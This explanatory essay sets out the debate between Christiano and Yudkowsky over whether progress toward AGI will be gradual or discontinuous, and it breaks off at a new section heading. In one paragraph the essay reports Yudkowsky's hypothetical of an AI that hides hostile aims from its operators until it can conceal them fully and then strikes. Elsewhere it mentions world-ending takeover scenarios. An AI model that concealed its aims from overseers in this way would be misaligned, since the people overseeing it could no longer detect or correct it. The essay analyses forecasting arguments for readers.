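# Why AI progress might be jumpier than progress in other technologies

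## What counts as a jump, and how the dispute arose

Most technologies, including batteries, cars and computer chips, improve a little each year. Since at least 2008, people who study the future of artificial intelligence have argued about whether AI will follow the same pattern. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across roughly the whole range of tasks that humans can, including sciences that are new to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold the discontinuity view, that AGI will arrive in a jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts hold the gradualist view, that AI will reach that level by steps of ordinary size, though possibly in quick succession.

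Much planning depends on whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. If it is gradual, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people would have time to test systems slightly below human level and to win government support. If it is sudden, people would have little warning and would need safety methods ready beforehand, without any trial and error.

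In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, Christiano said he expected AI to develop like early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels or genome sequencing. He understood Yudkowsky to expect something like nuclear weapons. Nobody thinks next year's solar panel will transform the world when this year's could not. Christiano therefore put the central puzzle to Yudkowsky, asking what argument for a jump in AGI would not also apply to solar panels or microscopes.

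Christiano saw two possible replies. One was that big jumps are common in technology, but slow adoption and regulation blunt their effects. The other was that AGI is, in his words, "atypical in how jumpy it will be". Yudkowsky's answers contain some of both. He said that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane would be as good an example for him as the atomic bomb, but also that he simply expected AGI to be different from coal, nuclear weapons or viral biology. We can test the first reply against the history of technology. That history is much less useful for testing the second, which is a claim about intelligence.

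### Measuring a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the later argument relies on this definition.

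Suppose the best battery on sale stored 100 watt-hours per kilogram twenty years ago and stores 200 today, and a manufacturer then releases one that stores 300. If we treat the past trend as a straight line, rising by 5 watt-hours per kilogram a year, the new battery represents twenty years of progress in one step. If we treat it as exponential growth, doubling every twenty years, the same battery represents a little under twelve years of progress. AI Impacts acknowledges that choosing between such trends is a matter of judgement.

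Real cases are not clear-cut either. In the ratings of chess programs, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress. For the board game Go, Christiano first estimated in a conversation with Yudkowsky that DeepMind's programs were about five years ahead of schedule. He then recalculated using rating points. Programs had gained about 3,200 points since 2012, against an earlier pace of about 200 a year, which amounted to sixteen years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for faster hardware and some inflation in the ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead. That is roughly the size above which AI Impacts considers discontinuities rare on measures that people care about.

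AI Impacts does not count the first appearance of a new kind of thing as a discontinuity in the number of such things. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, for example, the number of Xootr scooters rose from zero to one. That is infinitely many years of progress on that measure, but it is trivial, since every measure that starts at zero has such a jump. A defender of the discontinuity view may think that the arrival of AGI is exactly this kind of event. AI Impacts replies that an important novelty would also show up on some broader and older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is plausible for most products, but it assumes that there is time for the change to show up on the broader measure.

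### Why fast is different from discontinuous

A score that starts at 1 and triples every year goes 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 over five years. A second score also starts at 1 but gains one point a year, except for a single leap of thirty points: 1, 2, 3, 33, 34, 35. The first score ends far higher but has no discontinuity, because each step follows the earlier trend exactly. The second grows slowly except for one thirty-year discontinuity, when it gains in a single year what would normally take thirty.

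To outside observers, the first kind of curve can still feel like a jump. An Astral Codex Ten essay describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while observers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal. Everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200, though the rate of progress is the same. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay from the same blog, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

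Writers on the subject call this passage, from AI of modest impact to AI far beyond human ability, the takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration alone. In AI Impacts' summary of his scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) instead uses growth in world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow by this test if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows just under 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Even a slow takeoff would include four years of growth averaging about 19 per cent a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown.

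*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show how quick a "slow" takeoff could look. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, AI output triples every year, and human output stays constant at 1. Output in the years around the point where AI overtakes humans would be as follows.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
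| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling comes between years 5 and 6. Over the four years before it, the total almost doubles without ordinary growth in human output, and more than doubles with it. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, though few people living through years 3 to 6 would call it that.

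If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the curve is just as smooth, but the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans do. In the four years before that, AI has added only about an eighth to the economy. This takeoff therefore fails the test without any discontinuity. Christiano's criterion measures speed, so a takeoff that failed it would not by itself prove the discontinuity view right.

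Yudkowsky accepts that the test separates his forecast from Christiano's. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) discussion of the essay, he expects world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly ends the world, with no four-year doubling beforehand. But he objects to using world output as the measure. He thinks it would give no warning, because it is the sum of so many small things that its growth tends to continue as before whatever happens to any one of them.

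### Design, capability and effect

The dispute over measures rests on a distinction Yudkowsky drew in the same log, which is more useful for sorting the arguments than the words "slow" and "fast". He described a chain from technology to cognition to impact. Technology is the design of a system, made up of its ideas, components and training methods. Cognition is what the system can do, and impact is what happens in the world as a result. Any of the three might jump, and smooth progress in one does not guarantee smooth progress in the next.

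Consider the step from design to capability. The gradualist case makes much of precursors, earlier and slightly worse systems that contain most of a later system's technology. Yudkowsky grants that precursors nearly always exist. He denies that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights must have 95 per cent of the later system's ability. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, added rather little to the AI technology of its day, he argued, and yet it broke the trend in Go playing. (His favourite case is the small biological difference between chimpanzees and humans.)

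An AI's effects need not grow in proportion to its capability. In Yudkowsky's view, large gains can change little, since a driverless car that handles 99 per cent of road situations is worth almost nothing, and an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes years. He also imagines an AI that would act against its operators if it could hide what it was doing. If it waits at 95 per cent concealment and strikes at 100 per cent, a slight gain in ability has a catastrophic effect where earlier gains had no visible one.

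Christiano's claim was about what earlier systems could do. He argued that if an AI can "foom" (the participants' slang for explosive self-improvement) in a day, then years earlier there was an AI that could do it in a month, and that one would have foomed first. He said he had no strong view on whether some earlier system would contain 90 per cent of the technology, which was the sense of precursor that Yudkowsky attacked. He also conceded that individual projects leap forward all the time, for instance when somebody learns a missing trick. But he expected no such leaps from the best system in the world, because the leading projects have already made the easy gains.

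This concession narrows the dispute. Both men accept that new systems have ancestors and that something will improve abruptly. They disagree about how smoothly design turns into capability at the frontier, and how smoothly capability turns into effects. A list of AGI's forerunners would therefore do little to settle their disagreement. Yudkowsky remarked that, however sudden the takeoff was, someone could look back and find systems that foreshadowed it, including the language model GPT-3.

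In a further log, from 22 to 24 September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued over Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers first flew in 1903. Cotra used the example to contrast the two sides' views. As she understood Yudkowsky, he thinks Kitty Hawk corresponds to the arrival of AGI, and all AI so far belongs with the trains and carriages that came before. Christiano thinks it corresponds to something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and that the years since correspond to the long improvement of aircraft into a business. Cotra added that the first flight was not a discontinuity on the measures Christiano has in mind, which are things many people are working to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Almost nobody in 1903 was competing on height flown.

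Which reading is right depends partly on what AGI is. In a larger group discussion with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger of MIRI defined AGI as AI that generalises as humans do. Humans can do biochemistry and particle physics, although neither played any part in the environment that shaped their brains. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked why such a system should be anything other than regular AI on a larger scale. He argued that nuclear weapons jumped because they drew on new physics, whereas nobody would have expected anything special when a conventional bomb first became big enough to flatten a football stadium. Shah saw no counterpart to the new physics in AI, but Bensinger thought the human example was enough.

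### From 2008 to the present

The dispute first drew a wide readership in 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. Hanson expected a transition like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and no single moment stands out. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thought the whole process could take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains. That prediction now looks less likely because machine learning has advanced faster than brain scanning, and it made his version of gradualism easier to set aside.

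Ten years later, on 24 February 2018, Christiano published his essay, which made a new case for gradual progress. It contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across many. On the same day, Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, announced AI Impacts' list of reasons to expect discontinuous progress near AGI, and noted that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. The list gives counterarguments to each reason and, in most cases, describes what evidence would make the reason convincing. AI Impacts found none of the reasons persuasive but called the question open. Grace suspected that she was missing something, since many people who had thought about it gave substantial probability to a sudden and local takeoff.

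Yudkowsky did not answer at length until September 2021, first in a running commentary on Christiano's essay and then in live chat with him. Others joined the conversations, which continued into the autumn, and MIRI (2021) deliberately published the logs in raw form. MIRI's index summarizes the two positions in their starkest form. Christiano thinks that the essential technology for AGI already exists, in systems like GPT-3, and that steady scaling will increase its impact predictably over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody yet knows how to build AGI, and that when somebody finds out, the result will be surprising and will very quickly gain abilities that could save or destroy the world. Christiano was less categorical in conversation. According to Astral Codex Ten, he put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one third.

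Later commentary has tended to treat Christiano and Yudkowsky as the ends of a spectrum. An introduction to one of the logs, *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, calls Christiano's side "gradualists" and Yudkowsky's side "catastrophists". The second label conflates the belief that AGI will arrive suddenly with the belief that it will end in disaster. Christiano also worries about disaster, and he regards that worry as almost independent of the speed of takeoff.

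Some forecasters now don't fit on the spectrum. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving smoothly but its effect on the world to change abruptly. They think that AI far beyond human ability is only a few years away, and that the weaker systems before it will not have spread through the economy in time to double it, so they expect the world to fail Christiano's test.

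## The case that AI will improve gradually

Little of Christiano's case for gradual progress is specific to AI. In his 2018 essay, he argued that for most things people might want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to figure out and nearly as useful. If many people want the thing, some of them will build the worse version before anyone finishes the better one. The better one then makes only a modest difference, because the world has already adjusted to the worse one.

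The same should hold for AI. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly less intelligent one. In a passage he discusses with Yudkowsky, Christiano adds that this weaker system would already transform the world, making economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the stronger one would. People would therefore see major upheaval before the most powerful systems arrived.

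This rule of thumb has exceptions. A bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a river is useless, but a narrow bridge that reaches the other side is quite useful, and builders can choose to make the narrow one. Christiano similarly argues that if the ability to learn anything at all is very valuable, AI designers will aim for it as early as they can and accept a system that is slow or expensive.

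Yudkowsky and Christiano applied the argument to Codex, a model that writes computer code from a description, which OpenAI had released that summer. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, because the next-best coding assistant was useless. Christiano replied that Codex wasn't useful yet either, though it made a far better demonstration. He argued that a technology will jump if nobody tries to build it until the first version can have huge effects. But he thinks somebody usually builds it a little earlier, when it is nearly worthless, and its value grows as people improve it.

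Christiano also said, roughly, that he would be surprised by research whose results were worth vastly more than it cost. Results worth far less than the research cost would not surprise him at all, nor would a tenfold return in a case picked because it worked out well. On this view, a $10 million project may occasionally lead to a $100 million product, but it should almost never lead to one worth $1 trillion.

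### The argument from profit

Christiano also argues that investors would have reason to fund a less powerful AGI first. If someone can raise a certain sum today to train an AGI that could take over the world, he says, then six months ago it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half that sum and train an AGI that would merely transform the world, because they would have made absurd profits for six months. He argues similarly that if an AGI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a fairly large advantage and used it to seize the owner's assets.

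The same reasoning applies to earlier, smaller projects. If a 16-billion-dollar project is worth doing today, then an 8-billion-dollar one was worth doing six months ago, a 4-billion-dollar one a year ago, and a 1-billion-dollar one two years ago. Each would have paid for itself before the next began. Nobody could leap from obscurity to world domination, because investors would already have funded every profitable step on the way.

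An earlier project with half the money has less than half the effective resources, however, because its methods and chips are also older. Suppose a dollar spent on AI buys twice as much each year. Half the money, spent six months earlier, then buys only about 35 per cent as much, and the billion-dollar project two years back has one sixty-fourth of the final project's effective resources. The argument works only if a system built with about a third of the resources is already worth a fortune and its owners can collect that fortune within six months.

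Yudkowsky accepts part of this argument. He agrees that if technology led smoothly to ability, and ability to effect, it should be possible to make a lot of money from a primitive version of anything that could take over the world. But he doesn't think the progression is smooth. He also accepts that a company might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months before the end, but he doesn't think this would change the outcome.

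Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone could use the slightly weaker AGI at full strength without losing control of it, as the rival in Christiano's argument must. He thinks that an AI able to transform the world quickly, against the resistance of human institutions, would already be dangerous to run, and that sensible developers would hold it back until they could use it to prevent a catastrophe. In that case the slightly weaker AGI would exist but have no visible effect on the world.

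The profit argument therefore gives less independent support for gradual progress than it seems to. It depends on the assumption that somewhat less money buys a somewhat weaker system that people will still pay for. If that is true, there is a good case that investors will fund the intermediate steps. But if an $8 billion AI cannot do the one thing that makes a $16 billion AI valuable, investors have no profit to gain from funding it.

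### Neglect and crowding

Some technologies have clearly improved in jumps. Christiano usually attributes this to neglect, since it is easier to improve something on which people have spent little. For example, individual programmers wrote the best Go programs until a large laboratory took up the game. He regards that change as a one-off, because a field can pass from hobbyists to large laboratories only once.

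Rohin Shah gives an older example in a comment on the discussion by Christiano and colleagues. He estimates that when Gutenberg built his press, Europe was producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year, using about 25,000 person-years of labour. Presumably only a tiny part of that labour went into finding better ways to copy books, so a large industry had hardly any research behind it, and a large improvement had not yet been found.

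Christiano gives two reasons to expect gradual progress in a busy field. First, he strongly believes that valuable technology generally takes a lot of work. The longer people have searched an area, the surer he is that doing much better will take many separate improvements. Second, he thinks, with a little less confidence, that larger rewards attract more people. He calls the resulting gradual progress an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as semiconductors and machine learning. As the AI field grows, he becomes more confident that transformative AI will come from a giant industry rather than a single invention.

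A simple model shows how crowding shortens the leader's advantage. Suppose a discovery would take any one team ten years on average, and that teams search independently, with the same chance of success every month. With two teams, the first success comes after five years on average, and the other team then needs another ten. With twenty teams, the first success comes after six months on average, and the next about six months later. The leader's advantage falls from ten years to about six months, but the discovery is the same size. The conclusion that the jump itself gets smaller depends on Christiano's other reason, that in a well-searched field the remaining improvements are small and numerous.

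In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed how much investment a field needs before it becomes hard for one developer to pull ahead of the rest. Christiano estimated research spending at about 10 billion dollars a year for AI and 100 billion for computer hardware. He expected AI investment to reach trillions before AI transformed the world, by which time a shortage of skilled people would limit progress more than a shortage of money. Yudkowsky asked why it had to be trillions. He said hundreds of billions should be enough, given how hard it already is to make a chip with 50 per cent better transistors before TSMC, the leading manufacturer, does. Christiano agreed that pulling ahead would be hard at that level, though still possible.

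He also named conditions under which he would trust the argument less. If spending on AI research jumped from a total of 100 billion dollars over its whole history to a trillion in a single year, his expectations would move towards Yudkowsky's. He would also have little confidence in his forecast if AI had utterly transformed the world by 2025, because important assumptions behind it would have been wrong. His argument for gradual progress applies to a mature industry, so it is weaker if AGI arrives while the industry is still young or growing explosively.

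Yudkowsky agrees that things often take a lot of work, but he says Christiano's argument also requires that building AGI take something like $100 billion, that several parties spend $10 billion first, and that this $10 billion already buy a large part of the benefit. He says the work sometimes takes 20 or 200 people, and that teams of core researchers often stop getting better beyond about 50. If so, a great deal of extra money may add very few people who could find the next important idea.

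He also raised the case of Nvidia, the chip designer, whose AI chips sold at about ten times their cost by Christiano's own estimate, which suggests it faced little close competition. Christiano answered that Nvidia's lead had been worth little while it sold few chips outside gaming, and he expected rivals to reduce it. But demand soared after 2022, and in 2025 Nvidia still dominated the market at very high margins, even though wealthy competitors had much to gain by catching up. Its chips did improve in fairly regular steps, so the case is evidence against the idea that a crowded field quickly erodes a lead, but much weaker evidence against gradual progress.

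### Precursors that come to nothing

Yudkowsky mostly criticises the premise that a slightly worse version is nearly as useful. He accuses Christiano's essay of relying throughout on an intuition that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology should have at least 10 per cent of the impact, and he has trouble finding any clear case where this holds. He can't think of an earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. Nor can he think of a cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its inventor's ideas, and handled a tenth as many transactions.

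Yudkowsky's examples are less damaging than they look, because they compare a winner with its rivals. Christiano's claim is about how the best available system compares with the best one a little earlier. Amazon began in the 1990s as an online bookshop and took decades to reach its present size, so the company with a tenth of Amazon's value was Amazon itself some years before. Bitcoin was worth almost nothing when it appeared in 2009, and in 2010 a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Both started out nearly worthless and grew in value from there, much as Christiano would expect. The examples do show that coming second with most of the same ideas can be worth very little.

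His engineering examples are better. Both inventions had precursors that contained nearly all the technology but did not do the job nearly as well. Physicists in Chicago had a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain a chain reaction only about an hour before they had the first nuclear reactor that could. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aircraft that flew at a fifth of the speed. Christiano could reply that the first working versions did not do much either. The Chicago reactor produced hardly any power, and the Flyer carried no passengers.

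A slightly worse AI might also exist without attracting investment. Yudkowsky imagines a company whose board decides to spend 100 million dollars on scaling up a system after one exciting result. A historian could later find an earlier system that was almost as good, but nobody invested in it because it hadn't produced the exciting result. In this example, investment jumps even though the technology improves gradually. This is a stronger objection to the profit argument than to the precursor argument, because the profit argument depends on investors noticing the intermediate opportunities.

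A single missing trick can keep an AI system from working. Yudkowsky's example is a system that starts working only once its makers hear of batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises the training of neural networks. Christiano replies that the leading projects already know such tricks. His argument therefore depends on how crowded the field is, because the usefulness of a slightly worse system prevents a jump only if enough competent people have already tried the obvious missing pieces.

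### Secrets off the main path

Yudkowsky doubts that they will have. Part of his case depends on what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, valuable facts that are knowable but that few people know. In Christiano and colleagues' discussion, Rob Bensinger used the Wright brothers to illustrate two views of them. As Bensinger understands Yudkowsky, the brothers knew a secret. He takes Christiano to think that plenty of people could see roughly how to build an aeroplane, or at least where to look, but that the first ones would make nobody rich, and the Wrights succeeded because they cared about something other than money. Yudkowsky takes Christiano to think that the brothers may well have had a secret, but that one like theirs could survive only in a very small field, around a device with almost no direct value.

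Christiano thinks the Wrights "knew a bit of stuff", but he denies that this is usually enough to make something valuable. Their aircraft needed a great deal of improvement before it mattered commercially, and the industry grew up as aircraft improved. The brothers could find their secret because it had so little immediate value, whereas AGI would be enormously valuable and a great many people are looking for it.

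Yudkowsky asked Christiano what exactly this rules out. He suggested that the dangerous system might count as part of the AI industry by definition but come from an unusual corner of it, where one group invests a billion dollars before anyone else has invested a hundred million. Christiano agreed that, on some reasonable way of making the point precise, he predicts instead that the system would be a clear example of technology that already earns trillions of dollars. He added that if the world could end out of nowhere, products worth 100 billion dollars a year should also be appearing out of nowhere.

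In the model above, twenty teams keep each other's leads short because they are all searching for the same discovery. If only one team is looking in the right place, it will take ten years on average, and no other team will be close behind when it succeeds. Total spending on AI is therefore a poor measure of how many people are looking in the right place. Bensinger makes the related point that even a perfectly efficient market is not omniscient, so discoveries can still come as a surprise. His example of a long private search is Andrew Wiles, who worked in secret for seven years on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

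Christiano grants that a newcomer with an unexpected approach can win by a wide margin if that approach improves faster than the established one. But he is betting that the new approach will appear while it is still slightly worse than the existing ones, rather than when it is already far ahead. Cars, for example, were slow and unreliable for years before they displaced horses. The bet is reasonable when an inferior product has some buyers or its makers want investors, but it is weaker for a laboratory with plenty of money and a reason to keep its work secret.

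AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a harder case for the gradualist view. Yudkowsky says that its many components had precedents in the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them, and that the result shocked specialists who had already been shocked by the first AlphaFold. Christiano replied that he had no idea what the program was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was small. The problem was not obscure, as academic groups had competed in a public contest to predict protein structures every two years since 1994. But they lacked DeepMind's resources, so the problem can still count as neglected if we measure neglect by funding.

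In response to Thiel's idea, Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, pointed out that startups constantly claim to have found a secret that will revolutionise an industry, often with plausible arguments from physics or engineering. Karnofsky could not see how to give the jump that Yudkowsky and Bensinger describe more than a 5 per cent chance without giving all of these claims as much. Thiel has been a superb investor, but he has also backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky thinks none has come close to fulfilling them. Some made money by doing something far less exciting. This is evidence that world-changing secrets are rare, even for someone who searches for them professionally, but it does not show that they are rarer in crowded fields, which Christiano's argument requires.

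### Why the leader may have no near rivals

Yudkowsky's last objection starts from the difficulty of replacing exceptional people. He had heard that Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, looked hard for a successor with 90 per cent of his taste in design and could not find one, though he could offer almost unlimited money. Another successful founder told Yudkowsky that he would gladly pay 100 million dollars for someone who could do 80 per cent of what he did. Yudkowsky himself spent years writing essays meant to produce successors to his own work, because he thought the world must contain many people much like him who only needed better instruction. He considers the attempt largely a failure.

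From this he infers what he calls the Sparse World Hypothesis, that few people come close to matching an exceptional person, even at a particular job. He suggests that a person becomes exceptional by passing several thresholds at once, after which their skills compound. There are eight billion humans, all built to almost the same design, whereas AGI projects will be far fewer and far less alike. If even the best humans have few close rivals, he argues, we should not expect the leading AI project to have a rival at 90 per cent of its level.

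The evidence about Jobs is thin. When Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was recalling what an acquaintance, Nick Beckstead, had just told him. Ngo also pointed out that Apple's share price looked very healthy under Tim Cook, the successor Jobs did choose. Yudkowsky thinks Apple can no longer send a product back to its designers and demand something importantly different, but that is a judgement about taste and is hard to check.

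Carl Shulman, who has studied the economics of advanced AI, thought that ordinary statistics could explain the scarcity without any special thresholds. Very few people are near the top in several ways at once. Suppose a job needs someone in the top 1 per cent on each of four unrelated traits. Only one person in 100 million qualifies, or about 80 people in the world. With a fifth trait, we should expect fewer than one. Real talents are partly correlated, so more people qualify than in this example, but most of them will lack the right experience or interests. Karnofsky added that people who enter a field early often keep an edge over more talented people who come later.

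Shulman then applied the same approach to technology. Based on data on market shares and innovation, he expects the most advanced firms to be months to a few years ahead of their followers, often with one clear leader. This is more concentration than Robin Hanson expects. Shulman's explanation of high earnings also partly supports Yudkowsky's argument that a smooth change in input can produce a steep change in output. In winner-take-all markets, a small difference in ability can produce a very large difference in income, because the best performer or manager can now serve the whole world.

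Christiano thinks it is consistent to expect technologies to improve gradually even though people differ greatly. He expects progress in a field to resemble that field's past progress, and the record for people is different from the record for batteries or machine learning. Yudkowsky finds this too convenient. He compares it to saying that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, and then checking how the coin landed to decide which occasions are Heady.

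He has a point about the danger of picking comparisons afterwards. But even if we fully accept the Sparse World Hypothesis, it supports a large gap between the leader and everyone else, not a large step by the leader. A company with no close competitor can still improve its product by 10 per cent a year. The hypothesis weakens the premise that many people are trying, since it means that few of them may be good enough to count. It implies a jump only if the leader also skips the intermediate versions or keeps them to itself.

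### Crowding and imitation since 2024

The AI industry has become far more crowded since Christiano and Yudkowsky spoke. In early 2025 Microsoft announced plans to spend about 80 billion dollars on AI data centres in its financial year, while Amazon planned about 100 billion in capital spending, Alphabet 75 billion and Meta 60 to 65 billion. These plans totalled more than 300 billion dollars, about twice what the four companies had spent two years earlier, and the companies later raised them. Most of this money went into buildings and equipment, so it is not comparable with Christiano's 10 billion for research, but it does put the industry in the range where he thought pulling ahead would be hard. Spending grew quickly, but by much less than the tenfold increase in a single year that would have changed his mind.

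OpenAI's o1 shows how much of an advantage a secret can give in such a field. OpenAI released a preview of the model on 12 September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning, a method based on reward, to train o1 to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that the full version solved an average of 74 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, with a single attempt at each, while GPT-4o, its general-purpose model from four months earlier, solved 12 per cent. OpenAI did not publish the training method in any detail, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

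Other companies soon worked out how to build reasoning models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed one on 20 November, ten weeks after the o1 preview, and Google released an experimental one in December. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and by DeepSeek's own tests it roughly equalled o1 in mathematics. That was a little over four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after OpenAI released the full o1. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Anthropic followed with a reasoning model in February. In this case even an openly available model was only months behind, at the short end of the leads Shulman had described.

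This mostly fits Christiano's view of crowded fields. Several of the world's richest companies were working on language models, yet one of them found an important improvement that the others had not yet brought to market. The main ingredients were public. Researchers had been prompting models to reason step by step since 2022, and reinforcement learning was decades old. Competition did not stop the company from keeping its method secret, but it probably shortened the time the secret lasted.

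The public dates may also understate OpenAI's lead. In November 2023, ten months before the preview, press reports described a promising project on mathematical reasoning inside the company. Releasing o1 then showed competitors that the approach worked, which was a large part of the secret. They would have had less reason to hurry if OpenAI had kept the model for its own use. How much a lead of four months or a year matters depends on what the leader can do in that time. Christiano guessed in 2021 that once AI matched human output in a field, it would need about a year to double its impact. At that speed, a rival four months behind could still compete. If the doubling took a week, a four-month lead would allow about seventeen doublings.

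## The case that general intelligence is different in kind

Rob Bensinger thinks the record of other inventions tells us almost nothing about AGI. Even a hundred examples like the first steam engine and the first telescope, which did not take over the world, would matter little to him, because we already know that brains can. In the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, he compared people who appeal to such examples to a customer in a bookshop who keeps worrying that most shops don't sell books. He argues that someone building something like a new human should look at what humans did.

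Yudkowsky made a broader version of this claim in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. He argued that two processes in Earth's history have designed complicated things. Natural selection designed every living organism, and human brains designed everything from the handaxe to the nuclear reactor in a tiny fraction of the time. AGI would be the third. On this view, it belongs in the same category as natural selection and human beings, unlike batteries and aeroplanes, which don't design anything. In "Surprised by Brains", one of his essays from the debate, he imagines a sceptic in a world without brains who cannot believe that a mere organ could outdo millions of years of selection. The sceptic is wrong, even though the whole history of life up to that point supports his view.

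But two past cases are little evidence, and only one of them was fast. Natural selection took about three billion years to produce the first animals. The case for a jump therefore rests almost entirely on the human case, and on whether AGI will resemble a human mind more than it resembles earlier AI. Rohin Shah said he did not see why the human brain is different in kind from an ordinary image-recognition network.

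### Where a jump would come from

Late in their September 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano reached what Christiano called the real disagreement. Yudkowsky said that the AI that ends the world might be the first to scale with computing power, the first to reach "the real core of generality", the first past the feedback threshold, where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, or all three. Christiano thought these ideas were "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on it.

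The idea about computing power starts from the fact that human brains cannot grow much, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and a large brain needs a lot of food. Yudkowsky imagines somebody building an AI with the abilities that chimpanzees already have, such as a store of concepts and a memory for events, and then adding reflection, which he suggests is roughly what makes a human. Its owner could buy a hundred times as many chips to give it a brain a hundred times as large, which might run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast.

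In a separate conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed how well this described real systems. Ngo pointed out that it was then quite hard to improve a finished neural network by giving it more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that designers would probably replace such networks with ones that could use it. To some extent they have, since reasoning models like o1 do better when they run for longer. But in 2020 language models already improved when they were trained with more computing power, and no jump to AGI followed, so the ability to scale is not enough by itself to cause one.

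AI Impacts adds that if more hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using enormous amounts of it as they approach AGI. A large opportunity would remain unused only if it had appeared suddenly, for instance because someone had just found an algorithm that makes much better use of the same chips.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, thinks the largest gains will come this way. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, published by Bensinger, Soares says that each new kind of system has its own curve of improvement and that some of these curves are very steep at first. His example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built by taking apart and reworking the design of AlphaGo, and which learned much faster than AlphaGo had.

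Suppose the best existing AI scores 100 on some test and improves by 30 per cent a year, while a new kind of system starts at 1 and doubles every week. The new system trails for six weeks and takes the lead in the seventh. After ten weeks it scores 1,024, which the older system would have needed almost nine years to reach. The best score in the world has jumped, even though each system improved smoothly. Katja Grace replied to Soares that this is the only kind of discontinuity she cares about. A leap during training matters to her only if the finished system is much better than the one before it.

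A weaker version of the discontinuity view holds that AI progress is no jumpier than progress in other fields, but that jumps of the usual size can have much larger effects. A new release might be two years ahead of the trend, which would be unremarkable for a chess program. If those two years took an AI from needing a human researcher at every stage to needing none, the consequences could be enormous. In the September log by Christiano and colleagues, Ajeya Cotra doubted that Yudkowsky expected the technology itself to be much jumpier than Christiano did. Yudkowsky had said that going from subhuman to superhuman AI could take two hours in the middle of an explosion of self-improvement, or a couple of years, roughly what Christiano expects, if it went more like AlphaGo.

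This version needs no special mechanism of intelligence, but it does need some point at which a modest gain in ability makes a huge practical difference. A core of generality, meaning a compact mechanism that works across very many domains, would provide one, because an AI that had it could learn every field without having to master each one separately. AI Impacts calls this idea "one algorithm" and gives several reasons why people believe in something like it. For example, evolution seems to have found intelligence fairly quickly, and the mental moves that a Go player needs may be most of those that other intellectual work requires. AI Impacts was not persuaded, because people have invented plenty of simple things and discontinuities are still rare.

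### The argument from human evolution

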